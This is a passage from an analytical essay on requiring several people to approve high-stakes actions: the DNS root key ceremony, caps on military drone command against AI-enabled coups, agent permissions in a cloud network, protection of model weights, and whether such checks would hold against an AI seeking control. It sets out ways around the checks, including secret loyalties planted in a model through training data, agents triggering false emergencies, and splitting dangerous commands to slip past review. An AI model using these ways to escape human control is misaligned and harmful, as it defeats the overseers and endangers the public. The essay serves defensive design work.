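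The categories overlap. Bybit's signers had separate devices, but they all depended on one supplier, so they also lacked independence. Still, the pattern fits the earlier arithmetic, in which a second person removes most of the risk and a third person of the same kind removes very little. A second person would most clearly have helped in the two cases where somebody worked alone. Bybit, Ronin and Citibank already required several approvals. They needed an approver who saw different information, worked for a different organization or had different training.

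### The ceremony for the internet's root key

One of the most elaborate civilian examples, which seems to have worked well, protects the root key of the domain name system. This system is the internet's directory, which turns names such as those of websites into numerical addresses. Digital signatures guard it against forged entries, and each level of the directory authenticates the keys of the level below, starting with the root key at the top. ICANN, the non-profit organization that coordinates internet names, keeps copies of the root key in tamper-resistant devices at two sites, in California and Virginia.

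About four times a year, ICANN gathers people at one of the sites to use the key. Verisign, the company that maintains the top-level list, has working keys that sign the list from day to day, and the root key has to sign those. Seven volunteers from the internet community, called crypto officers, are assigned to each site. They come from different countries and do not work for ICANN. At least three of the seven must take part. A typical ceremony goes roughly like this:

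1. Two ICANN staff members, an administrator and a witness, let the participants into the ceremony room. Neither can open it alone.
2. Two other employees each open one safe. One safe holds the signing device and a laptop, and the other holds the smartcards that activate the device, in small deposit boxes.
3. Each crypto officer opens a box with a personal key, while the administrator uses a second key. The officer takes out a card in a sealed, numbered bag, and participants compare the number with the record from the last ceremony.
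4. The administrator starts the laptop, which has no hard drive and no network connection, from a disc whose contents the participants have verified. Three officers' cards then activate the signing device.
5. The administrator loads Verisign's request, and the laptop computes a short fingerprint of it. A Verisign representative reads out the company's own copy of the fingerprint as a list of ordinary words, and everyone checks that the two match.
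6. The device signs the keys. Participants seal the equipment and cards in new numbered bags and lock them away again.

The officers' smartcards stay in ICANN's safes, so three dishonest officers would still need ICANN's staff to let them in and open the safes. The staff would need three officers' keys or a drill to get the cards. Drilling would leave traces, and the broken seals would show up at the next ceremony. Seven other volunteers hold cards for recovering the key from backups if ICANN loses the working devices, and recovery requires five of them.

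The fingerprint check in the fifth step addresses the problem that defeated Bybit's signers. Participants learn what they are about to sign from two sources, the laptop and a person at Verisign, so an intruder would have to corrupt both to deceive them. The check is slow, which matters little when it happens four times a year, but signers at a busy exchange would soon start skipping it if they had to do it for every transfer.

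Because the ceremony is rare, everyone also has time to prepare. ICANN publishes a script in advance, so participants know what should happen next and can object to any departure from it. It also streams the ceremony live and publishes the logs, recordings and software, so an insider would have to cheat in front of viewers who could replay every step. Outside auditors review the process too.

Preparation also reduces the pressure to skip steps. Each ceremony normally produces about three months of signatures, well before the internet needs them. In February 2020 a lock failed on one of the safes in California, and ICANN postponed the ceremony for four days, without internet users noticing, while locksmiths drilled the safe open. A missile crew with a launch order or a bank with a payment due that afternoon doesn't have that much time to spare.

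Nobody is known to have misused the root key since the first ceremony in June 2010. The method applied earlier to nuclear weapons shows that sixteen years without known misuse only rule out a yearly risk above about 17%. A lack of interest may also partly explain the record, because a criminal who wants to redirect a bank's website can attack the company that registered its name, which is much easier than forging the root of the whole directory.

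The pandemic strained the system more than any known attack has. By April 2020 most crypto officers could not travel, so four of them mailed their deposit-box keys to ICANN in tamper-evident bags. Staff opened the boxes in their place while the officers watched over a video link. For that one ceremony, ICANN's employees held everything they needed to use the root key. ICANN had explained the plan publicly beforehand, and it signed nine months of keys instead of three to avoid repeating the arrangement soon.

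## Requiring several people to authorize military AI

Seizing a country has usually required the cooperation of thousands of people, some of whom may refuse, while a bank transfer or a missile launch needs the consent of only a few. On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Special forces broke windows to enter the building, but enough legislators reached the chamber to vote against martial law about two and a half hours after the declaration. The head of the army's special forces later testified that Yoon had phoned and told him to drag the legislators out, and that he had not done so. Yoon denied giving the order.

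Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI, writes in its 2026 article *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* that the commanders who refused orders probably prevented a greater catastrophe. This is hard to prove because the quick vote also mattered, but the soldiers' reluctance helped the legislators hold that vote.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could end a coup leader's dependence on other people. They mean AI that outperforms the best human experts at planning, hacking and weapons design, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. A general with such an army would not have to persuade soldiers to surround a parliament. If civil servants went on strike afterwards, he could replace them with AI too.

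Military AI could be used to seize power in at least four ways. A head of state could insist that the machines obey him above all, perhaps citing his role as commander-in-chief. Someone at an AI company could build in a secret loyalty that testers miss. A group with far better hacking tools than anyone else could take over machines already in service. Or a company or official could secretly build a new robot army. Requiring several people to approve orders works directly only against the first. Machines with a secret loyalty would ignore the requirement, hackers would try to bypass it, and whoever built a secret army would leave it out.

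In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson suggests that 10% of a robot force could be enough for a coup if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. He draws on the work of Naunihal Singh, who has studied how military coups succeed. According to Singh, plotters win by convincing the rest of the armed forces that they have already won, which is why they seize radio stations. Soldiers who dislike the coup then stay out of it because they think everyone else supports it.

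All of this depends on AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, as Forethought acknowledges. People would still have to arm, transport and repair the first autonomous weapons, and they could refuse. A ruler's dependence on other people would therefore probably shrink gradually, leaving some time to write rules.

### Separate commanders or several approvals

The 2025 report recommends that no single person control enough military AI to stage a coup, and outlines two ways to do this. In one, the armed forces keep their ordinary chain of command, and each junior officer controls a small group of weapons. A general can use a large force only by going through those officers. In the other, a large group of weapons acts as one, but several people must approve its orders. Bigger changes to its objective could require more approvals, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders.

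Forethought's 2026 article suggests similar rules to make it harder to use autonomous weapons against domestic opponents. These rules include multi-party authorization, a limit on how much autonomous force one human can command, and geofencing, which confines a weapon to a set area. The article offers them as ideas for others to develop and gives no numbers.

Exceptions make geofencing difficult. The 2025 report tentatively proposes that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, so that only human soldiers could deal with an uprising. The weapons could still fight foreign invaders on home soil, but someone would have to decide who counted as an invader, and a president planning a coup could claim that protesters were foreign agents. A geofence also needs reliable position data, which is hard to guarantee when an enemy is jamming satellite navigation.

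Forethought also wants developers to train military AI to obey the law and refuse illegal orders. That would restore something like the South Korean commanders' refusal, but Forethought acknowledges that it is unclear what an AI system should do when rival authorities disagree about what is legal. Training may also fail in situations it did not cover. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns that machine-learning systems do not behave in reliably predictable ways outside their training conditions. A cap or a second signature has the advantage that ordinary software can enforce it, regardless of what the AI concludes is legal.

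### Ten thousand drones and twenty commanders

Suppose a country has 10,000 armed drones and lets no commander control more than 500. It needs twenty commanders, and a faction that wants half the force has to win over ten of them. If the faction needs only 10% of the force, as Davidson suggests, it has to win over only two.

The table shows the probability that enough commanders would join a coup if each independently has a 10% chance (an invented figure) of joining.

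| Share of the force needed | Cap of 500 drones, 20 commanders | Cap of 100 drones, 100 commanders |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 10 commanders; about 7 in a million | 50 commanders; practically nil |
| One tenth | 2 commanders; 61% | 10 commanders; 55% |

A lower cap helps little in the bottom row. It raises the number of commanders the faction needs from two to ten, but it also gives the faction five times as many commanders to recruit from. The cap makes such a coup unlikely only if the share of the force that the plotters need is well above the share of commanders who would join them. Lowering it still has some value, because to find ten willing commanders among a hundred, the plotters must approach many more officers, any of whom might report the plot.

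The commanders' choices may not be independent either. A president who appoints all twenty can choose people loyal to him, and one convincing lie about an enemy plot could persuade most of them at once.

Requiring several approvals for the whole force creates a different risk, because enough officials acting together could seize all of it. Suppose five of nine senior officials must approve any order to the 10,000 drones. One disloyal official then controls no drones, rather than the 500 he would have under the cap. But five who agree control all 10,000, while even ten disloyal commanders under the cap would have only half. A state could combine the methods by requiring two approvals within each group of 500 and more approvals for operations that use several groups.

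These numbers don't matter if one administrator can change the cap. He could raise it from 500 to 10,000 and assign every drone to one commander. The plot would then need two people instead of ten, or only one if the administrator could name himself commander. The Bybit thieves did something similar when they replaced the program governing the wallet.

Changing the cap should therefore require at least as many people as the cap is meant to involve, and they should not all work for the same commander. Engineers could also build the limit into the drones, so that each accepts orders only from its own commander's key and replacing the key requires two people to handle the drone. An administrator at headquarters could not then transfer 9,500 drones with one command. This would be a drawback in wartime, when a commander may be killed and someone has to take over his 500 drones quickly. As a compromise,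 several officers together could be allowed to reassign them remotely for a few hours.

Forethought's report recommends a remote off-switch for use if the weapons ever join a coup. Humans would control it, and it would not depend on the AI's own judgement. The switch needs similar care, because if one person could turn off all the loyal drones, a faction with 500 drones of its own might face no armed opposition. Giving each group of drones a separate switch would prevent that, but loyal officers would then need longer to stop a coup that had spread across many groups.

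### American rules up to December 2026

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a requirement that one person's judgment can satisfy. American diplomats explained in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

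The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not require even one person to approve each attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained before the 2023 revision that the policy never used the phrase "human in the loop". Anyone who wanted to develop an autonomous weapon had to get it through a rigorous senior review or show that it was exempt. Such a review can involve several officials, but they approve a type of weapon, not the orders someone later gives it.

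Some weapons need human approval only because they are set up to require it. Anduril, an American arms company, makes the Altius drone, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to decide whether the drone attacked. Just Security attributes that restriction to both the drone's design and its operating procedure. If the restriction depends more on the procedure than on the design, an armed force could remove it by rewriting the operating manual.

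President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The 2023 edition still appears to be the latest public version. One aim of the update is to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command". That should help against a malfunctioning machine or a hacker, but not against a commander at the top of the chain who gives an unlawful order.

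The memorandum also weakens a protection that Forethought counted on. The 2025 report argued that contracts between AI companies and governments could forbid dangerous uses, and that a government could not change those terms by itself. A government can, however, choose a supplier that demands less. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), in February 2026 the Pentagon rejected limits set by the AI company Anthropic, which would not allow its products to be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of US citizens. The memorandum then directed agencies to end contracts with companies that wish to limit government use, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets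 Right and Leaves Unresolved*, describe the target more narrowly as companies that do so repeatedly. They add that the memorandum makes the military chain of command, not outside regulators, accountable for the use of AI.

The Pentagon is planning a single command for autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026, and the acting Army secretary ordered a separate Army command the next day, according to Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026). Hegseth wants a path to the joint command by October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the joint command's four-star head would need Senate confirmation, and that a Senate committee's defense bill would authorize a similar command with its own budget. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon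 memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that the project's leaders had set deadlines for the next steps.

The published plans mostly concern buying, staffing and testing. They do not show that one officer could direct every drone in a crisis. But the Pentagon has not yet settled how the command will work, so this would be a good time to decide how much force any one person in it may control.

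The rules on nuclear weapons are firmer about human involvement, but they do not require a second person. The 2022 American commitment and the policy statement in the fiscal year 2025 defence act both concern human control of nuclear use. A 2023 Senate bill, which did not become law, would have gone further by denying money for any system that let AI launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) note that the 2022 commitment did not mention AI systems that advise on nuclear decisions. They want governments to ban or tightly limit such advice.

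In November 2024, President Joe Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was progress, since the United States, Britain and France had already urged China to make such a commitment. But it was not a treaty and had no means of verifying compliance. It would also allow a president to decide alone to launch, as US practice does.

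No publicly known US rule written for military AI requires more than one human to authorize an attack. The nuclear forces still have two-person rules, but these apply to crews and technicians who handle nuclear weapons, not to officers commanding drones.

### Orders that look valid

Even ten commanders give little protection if they all accept the same false order. A digital signature can show which key signed an order and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the key's owner signed willingly, whether the order is lawful or whether the reasons behind it are true. According to Blair, after investigators found in the 1990s that hackers might be able to broadcast launch orders to submarines, the Navy stopped crews from immediately obeying unexpected launch orders.

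A drone that obeys every correctly signed order does not pause in this way. The South Korean commanders could see that their soldiers were outside a parliament, but a drone might receive only coordinates and a description of its targets. The officers commanding the drones could still notice that something was wrong if they had other sources of information. But in one of Forethought's scenarios, plotters hack an AI adviser that most of the armed forces use and make it tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support.

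The Navy's precaution could work for drones too. A rule could require each commander to speak to someone they know over a separate channel and ask what is happening if an order arrives without warning or sends drones towards the country's own capital. The delay of minutes or hours would matter less at home in peacetime than in a battle.

### Delay, jamming and rivals

Speed is the usual reason for reducing human control. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new doctrine for choosing targets, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. The doctrine envisages systems in which AI starts an action and humans monitor it, and warns that future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. A drone swarm may leave a defender only seconds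 to respond, too little time for two officers to confer about each drone.

Several officers could jointly approve a mission instead of each shot. They could authorize a group of drones to attack certain kinds of target in a certain area until a certain time, and the drones could then act quickly within those limits. But such an approval can go out of date. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm against a tank formation it detected 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one. Either the original approval would have to cover that possibility, or the drones would need a new one.

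Modern armies jam each other's radio links, and a drone that needed a second approval in mid-flight would be useless whenever the jamming worked. In February 2025, according to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia deployed a drone called the V2U that can operate without a link and reportedly choose its own targets. In Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields that June, operators selected the targets, but the drones could continue if they lost the signal.

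Commanders can avoid the problem of jamming by giving all the approvals before launch and storing the limits on the drone. The drone would need no signal to continue, and it would stop when its time ran out. But nobody could recall it in the meantime, just as a PAL gives no protection once the crew has the code. That may be acceptable for a short attack on a military target abroad, but it would be much riskier for thousands of drones on patrol at home. Commanders could instead require those drones to land if they lost contact.

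Rivals might also gain an advantage by doing without such rules. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that China, Israel, Russia and the United States refused to sign a joint declaration at a summit on military AI in February 2026. An international agreement on caps therefore looks unlikely for now. Forethought's 2026 article accepts that some of its proposed rules may slow the adoption of AI, and that protecting democracy matters only if the democracy survives foreign competition. It therefore favours safeguards that reduce military strength only slightly.

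A state could cap how many drones each commander controls. This would not reduce the total number of drones or change what they can do, although it would make large operations harder to coordinate. Waiting for several people to authorize an order does more harm in a fast battle, so a state could apply the requirement most strictly at home and to orders that combine many groups of drones. A general abroad would then have much more freedom than one in the capital, where a coup is most likely to succeed.

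A government can require several people to authorize military AI without waiting for its rivals to do the same, because the rule mainly protects a state from its own officers and leaders. Chinese and Russian leaders also have reason to fear a general with 10,000 obedient drones, but they, like an American president, have less reason to limit how many drones obey them.

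## Requiring several people to authorize changes to infrastructure and AI models

Operators of power stations, chemical plants and computer networks can use written standards to decide when a command needs approval from two people. These standards deal mainly with human insiders and outside attackers, but operators can apply the same rules to commands that an AI system proposes.

### Two approvals, except in an emergency

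The broadest of these standards is *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its control AC-3(2) requires two authorized people to approve certain commands before a system carries them out. Each organization chooses which commands the control covers. A power company could list every change to the equipment that protects its lines, or only the deletion of old files, and either way it would nominally have dual authorization. NIST also suggests rotating the duty to reduce the risk of collusion, since conspirators then can't count on being paired with each other.

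Industrial plants have their own standard, IEC 62443. Part 3-3 covers whole control systems, and Part 4-2 covers their components. According to *IEC 62443 3-3*, a summary of Part 3-3, a system should allow dual approval for actions that could seriously affect an industrial process, but only at level 4, the highest of four security levels. Part 4-2, published by the International Society of Automation (ISA, 2018), also calls for dual approval only at level 4. Its example is a change to a set point, the target value, such as a temperature, that a controller is set to maintain.

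Level 4 is meant to protect against highly motivated attackers with sophisticated methods and extended resources. A plant that chooses level 3 doesn't need equipment capable of dual approval. Even at level 4, the component standard only requires equipment to support dual approval, so someone at the plant still has to turn it on. The requirement doesn't specify that both approvers must be human, and the same passage counts software processes among a system's users. NIST refers to two "individuals", which makes it harder to argue that a program can give the second approval.

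Both standards warn about emergencies. ISA advises against dual approval when someone must act immediately to protect health, safety or the environment, as in an emergency shutdown. Tenable's *AC 3(2)* reproduces what appears to be an older version of the NIST control, which also exempted immediate responses needed for public and environmental safety. STIG Viewer's *V 35169* (2013), a related entry in a security checklist for software, explains that getting the second approval causes delay. The current NIST text only tells organizations to consider the risk of requiring dual approval in such cases.

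The softer wording seems better, because stopping is not always safe. Shutting down an overheating chemical reactor usually protects people, but cutting off a city's electricity can kill them. If one person may order any shutdown, a saboteur at a power company could cut the power without an accomplice. A company could let one person stop a dangerous process but require two to restart it or turn off its alarms. It could also require two people for any shutdown that would endanger the public, unless automatic equipment has already detected a fault. Similarly, one Minuteman launch centre can block a launch but needs a second centre to launch immediately.

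### AI agents in a cloud provider's network

*Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes how a large cloud provider limits the AI agents that help run its network. All six authors work at Microsoft, but they do not name the provider. The agents, which are built on language models, investigate faults and recommend repairs across hundreds of data centres, where one misconfigured device could cut off millions of users.

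The more harm an operation could do, the more authorization it needs:

| Operation | How long permission lasts | What an agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Reading data and diagnosing faults | Indefinitely | Act alone |
| Changing configurations | Up to 8 hours | Act only through a playbook |
| Writing to live systems | One operation, after several people approve | Nothing; it cannot start the request |

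A playbook is a fixed sequence of steps that people have reviewed and tested in advance. An agent that finds a fault can trigger a suitable playbook to repair it. This resembles predelegation, because people approve the steps beforehand and the agent helps decide when to use them. Other limits reduce the harm from a bad decision. For example, a permission might apply only during an active incident and to no more than ten devices.

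Agents cannot start a multi-party approval, however good their record. Malik and colleagues argue that a system with unpredictable behaviour should never be able to authorize its own high-risk operations. The ban probably also helps by preventing agents from overwhelming reviewers with requests. But a person can still start a request on an agent's recommendation, and the reviewers may then see the problem largely as the agent described it.

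Each agent also works on behalf of a particular person and can do only what that person's permissions, its own permissions and the current task all allow. An agent therefore can't give a junior engineer the powers of a senior one. However, the person must be logged in, which makes it harder to use agents for faults that occur at night.

The system ran for eight months with more than 20 agents and 60 playbooks, and Malik and colleagues report no unauthorized write operations. It blocked all 47 detected attempts to gain extra privileges and wrongly refused 0.3% of legitimate operations. Agents regularly tried to use tools outside their permitted set because they hallucinated abilities they did not have.

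These are the designers' own figures. An "unauthorized" write is one that broke the permission rules, so the count would miss a harmful change that the rules allowed. The 47 attempts include only those that were detected. Even if they were a fair sample, the method used earlier for the nuclear record would rule out only success rates above about 6%.

The paper also leaves unclear how heavily the provider used the system. The abstract mentions thousands of operations a day by agents and playbooks together, while a table gives 450 a day for the agents. Playbooks ran 1,474 times during the measurement period. If that period was the full eight months, they ran about six times a day, few enough for two people to review every run beforehand.

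An attacker could target the permission rules themselves. Each engineering team maintains the rules for its own tools in text files. A change needs a reviewer's approval and takes effect within 30 seconds. The median time to change a rule fell from 5.3 days to 0.8 when the provider moved from central management to this arrangement. Faster changes are convenient, but anyone who can loosen a rule can give an agent a power it lacks. Certain platform-wide limits reduce this risk because teams cannot override them. Loosening any other rule should require at least as many people as issuing the commands it would allow, as with the cap on each commander's drones.

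### Who may copy or change a model's weights

An AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its owner's safeguards, and anyone who alters them can change how it behaves.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules to protect AI model weights from the world's most capable spies, in operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The document is a preliminary draft dated March 2026, from a non-profit task force whose technical group includes security engineers from leading AI companies. The task force wants those companies to be able to reach this level of security by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to.

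The NIST control on dual authorization leaves organizations to choose which commands require two people's approval. The draft adopts this control and still lets companies choose the commands, but with emphasis on operations that involve the most capable models or the cryptographic keys protecting them. For operations on model weights, at least one of the two people must be a custodian, someone in the most thoroughly vetted of five grades of staff.

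Requiring at least one of the two approvers to be a custodian greatly reduces the number of pairs who could conspire. Suppose a company has 100 engineers with some access and five custodians. If any two of these 105 people could approve a copy, there would be 5,460 possible pairs, but only 510 of them include a custodian. The requirement also makes the custodians obvious targets for bribery and threats, and Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet people well enough against a foreign intelligence service. They leave open whether governments will have to help.

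The same grade controls entry to the equipment rooms. Two authorized people must be present at all times, and anyone below the top grade needs an escort. This resembles a nuclear no-lone zone and may prove as hard to maintain as the NSA's rule for its data centres.

Companies could enforce joint approval by splitting a cryptographic key between two people, or by using software that waits for both to approve. A split key is harder to bypass, because an administrator who alters the approval software still lacks the other person's share. But if the key encrypts a model's weights, the weights must be decrypted whenever the model runs, and people cannot assemble the key by hand for every answer. The draft therefore calls for chips that decrypt the weights only inside the chip. Current commercial chips do not fully meet the draft's requirements.

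Another measure in the draft would physically limit how fast data could leave the protected area, slowing down thieves who had already obtained the necessary approvals. If the weights took up one terabyte and the connection out carried one megabit per second (again, invented figures), copying them would take about 93 days. Like a PAL, the limit mainly delays thieves, which helps only if someone notices the theft.

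Two reviewers who approve operations one at a time may also approve every step of an attack in good faith. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker could combine several operations, each of them authorized, to extract data. To catch this, the reviewers would need to see the recent sequence of operations, and preferably where the data had gone.

Joint approval probably works better against copying weights than against harmful changes to them. Almost any engineer would be suspicious of a request to copy a model to an outside computer, but a request to train it on a million new examples looks routine, even if a few hundred of them would give the model a secret loyalty. Reviewers could approve that request without being able to recognize the harm. The draft requires automatic screening and some human review of outside data, but it acknowledges that nobody can yet reliably detect such examples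 when a skilled attacker has prepared them.

The draft also does not require people to approve everything an AI system does. It provides for AI models to write and run research experiments, and it allows this code to run without full human review if it stays in a confined area away from the weights. Only tested and signed code may run beside the weights. The draft treats a misaligned AI model as a kind of insider, but this first version contains no measures designed specifically against one.

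The document by Thiergart and colleagues is more a plan for the future than a description of what laboratories do now. They write that some of its requirements depart significantly from current practice. They thank security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI for their contributions, but note that these people do not necessarily endorse the whole document.

### Two people for a biometric match

The European Union's AI Act requires a second person in one narrow case: remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. Under Article 14(5), at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm a match before an organization acts on it.

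The word "separately" matters because a second reviewer who simply trusts the first adds nothing. Even separate reviewers may make the same mistake, though, if both see the same blurred image with the same name beside it. The article also lets EU or national law waive the requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where the law considers it disproportionate. These are among the uses where a false match could do the most harm.

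The rule was due to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review, an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The duties for biometric identification apply from 2 December 2027.

### Reviewing 2,000 commands a day

Suppose that AI agents at a power company propose 2,000 commands a day, each command requires approval from two people, and each reviewer needs two minutes to understand a command. The reviews would take about 133 hours a day, so the company would need about 17 reviewers working eight-hour shifts without breaks. Most companies would probably let reviewers spend only a few seconds on each command, or drop the rule.

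Reviewing only the riskiest commands makes the work manageable:

| Share reviewed | Commands a day | Time for each of two reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2,000 | 67 hours |
| 10% | 200 | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| 5% | 100 | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 1% | 20 | 40 minutes |

Reviewing a smaller share of commands also helps reviewers stay alert. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) cites research on warning fatigue, in which people who see too many warnings start to approve them without reading. If one command in 10,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who read every command would see a dangerous one every five days. If software could rank commands by risk and put 90% of the dangerous ones in the top 1%, a reviewer who read only that 1% would find that about one in 110 was dangerous.

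The gain depends on how well the software selects dangerous commands for review. At that rate, the company would face about 73 dangerous commands a year. If the software selected 90% of them and the reviewers caught 90% of those, about 14 would get through. If the reviewers instead read every command but were so tired that they caught only half of the dangerous ones, about 36 would get through. Reviewers who read everything and stayed alert would miss only seven, but the company would have to pay for all 17 reviewers.

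### Choosing the riskiest 1%

Software can first reject commands that break fixed rules, such as a voltage limit, without taking up anyone's time. But a command can follow every rule and still not be what its user wanted. Bhatia and Neuman argue that no system can definitively verify that a command matches its user's intent, because nobody has a formal definition of intent. They would have systems estimate the match, state how uncertain the estimate is, and require more confidence for actions that are harder to reverse. In their view, reversibility should be the main measure of risk because it determines whether a mistake can be remedied.

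Reversibility is a good starting point for ranking commands, because a company can usually restore an old setting but can't recover weights that someone has copied. But if a command cuts off a hospital's electricity, patients may die even if an operator restores it after ten minutes. The ranking should therefore also consider what a command could do before anyone reversed it, and how many people or machines it would affect.

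Reviewers should always check commands that weaken the safeguards, even if they are easy to reverse. These include commands that change permissions, logs, or the risk ranking itself. Someone who could quietly move a command out of the riskiest 1% would not need to deceive any reviewers. For the same reason, the agent proposing a command should not decide how risky it is.

An attacker who learned the ranking could split one dangerous change into many small ones that each looked harmless. Reviewers could make this harder by also checking a random 20 of the other 1,980 commands each day. This would take them another 40 minutes, and if an attacker needed 100 small commands, they would have about a 64% chance of checking at least one. They might still see nothing wrong with it unless they could also see the commands before and after it.

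Refusing a command can also cause harm. Bhatia and Neuman give the example of an AI assistant that pays a deposit on a flat, then stops because the letting agency's system requires too much personal data. The security software has worked correctly, but the user loses the deposit. An engineer replacing a network connection could similarly be left without one if reviewers approved removing the old connection but not starting the new one. Asking reviewers to approve the whole sequence in advance, along with a tested way to undo it, would be safer.

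The paper proposes attaching the undo step to the digital permission. It also warns that easy recovery might tempt developers to weaken the earlier checks. No measurements support this hypothesis, but the effect it describes resembles the overconfidence that Sagan blamed in the Challenger disaster.

### Who may bypass the second person

Companies need a way to act when a second approver cannot be reached in time, or operators will invent one. NIST's control AC-3(10) allows an override in cases such as a threat to human life. The organization decides beforehand who may use it and under what conditions, and the system records each use. The industrial standard has a similar provision from level 3 upwards. A supervisor can give an operator extra powers for a set time or series of events, so the operator can respond without logging out and in again.

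Equipment at a level 4 plant must support both this override and dual approval, so the plant's managers have to decide whether the override can suspend dual approval. If it can, one supervisor may be able to do alone what normally takes two people. The managers could allow the override for actions that stop or contain an accident, but not for changes to safety limits. The Air Force makes a similar distinction, since an emergency may excuse a breach of the two-person rule but never a launch without a valid order.

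By that logic, few emergencies would justify letting one person copy an AI model's weights or give an agent new permissions. An engineer may urgently need to disconnect a model that is causing harm, but can do so without copying its weights.

In the cloud provider's network, Malik and colleagues allow human operators, but not agents or automatic workflows, to connect directly to a network device through an emergency route known as "break-glass". This stops an agent from declaring an emergency and giving itself access. However, an agent or intruder could still cause a fault or false alarm that leads a person to use the route. Before using it, an operator should therefore confirm the emergency from a source that the agent cannot alter, such as a separate instrument or a call to staff at the site.

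Emergency powers also need to expire. NIST recommends that systems remove emergency accounts automatically after a fixed period rather than rely on an administrator to do it. Using the override should immediately alert someone outside the operator's team who can cancel it. Reviewing the record the next day would be too late to stop a saboteur who needs only ten minutes, though it may deter an employee who wants to keep his job.

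A company that often uses its emergency route probably has too few approvers. In the earlier example of 20 risky commands a day, if each reviewer is unavailable 1% of the time, independently of the others, a company with only two reviewers, both of whom must approve, would lack an approver for about 145 commands a year. With three on call, any two of whom could approve, the number would fall to about two, so operators would have far fewer reasons to act alone.

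## Whether multi-party authorization would hold against an AI seeking control

Officers and engineers devised the nuclear safeguards to stop disloyal insiders, thieves and allied armies. An AI seeking control would be a different kind of opponent. It might follow an attacker's instructions, pursue goals that its training produced by accident, or carry out an ordinary task in a way nobody wanted. There is no public record of an AI system taking control of a weapon or a power grid, so any forecast must rely on the nuclear comparison, experiments and a few smaller incidents.

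Requiring several people to approve an action would reliably stop such a system only under six conditions:

1. Every route to the action passes through the check.
2. The AI cannot use the approvers' keys.
3. The approvers can see what they are approving.
4. The approvers are independent, so they rarely make the same mistake.
5. They have time to understand the request.
6. They can refuse under pressure.

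Multi-party authorization can fail if one of its conditions is broken. Bybit's signers could not see what they were signing, so the thieves did not have to steal their keys.

### Routes that avoid the check

Nuclear forces come fairly close to having a check on every route to using a weapon. A state has at most a few thousand weapons, it built all of them, and a permissive action link (PAL) blocks anyone without the code, whether a pilot, a thief or a machine. Even so, the United States took decades to cover the main routes. Its submarines had no coded switch until about 1997, and no lock controls the warnings that might lead a president to order a launch.

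A power grid has far more places where a command can do harm than a nuclear arsenal does, including switches, controllers, staff accounts and software updates. Suppose, for illustration, that engineers overlook one control point in 10,000. They would have about a two-in-three chance of overlooking none of 4,000 weapons, but they would overlook about 100 of a grid's million control points. An unprotected switch usually matters much less than an unprotected warhead, so a power company can concentrate on the points where one command could cause a blackout. But it then has to know how smaller failures might combine.

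Some of the routes also belong to other organizations. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three settings for AI agents. In the first, a single organization governs every agent. In the second, several organizations share agreed rules, but none can impose its own controls on the whole system. In the third, the open internet, no central authority governs the agents. A power company can require two approvals for its own agents' commands, but it cannot impose that rule on a supplier's agents.

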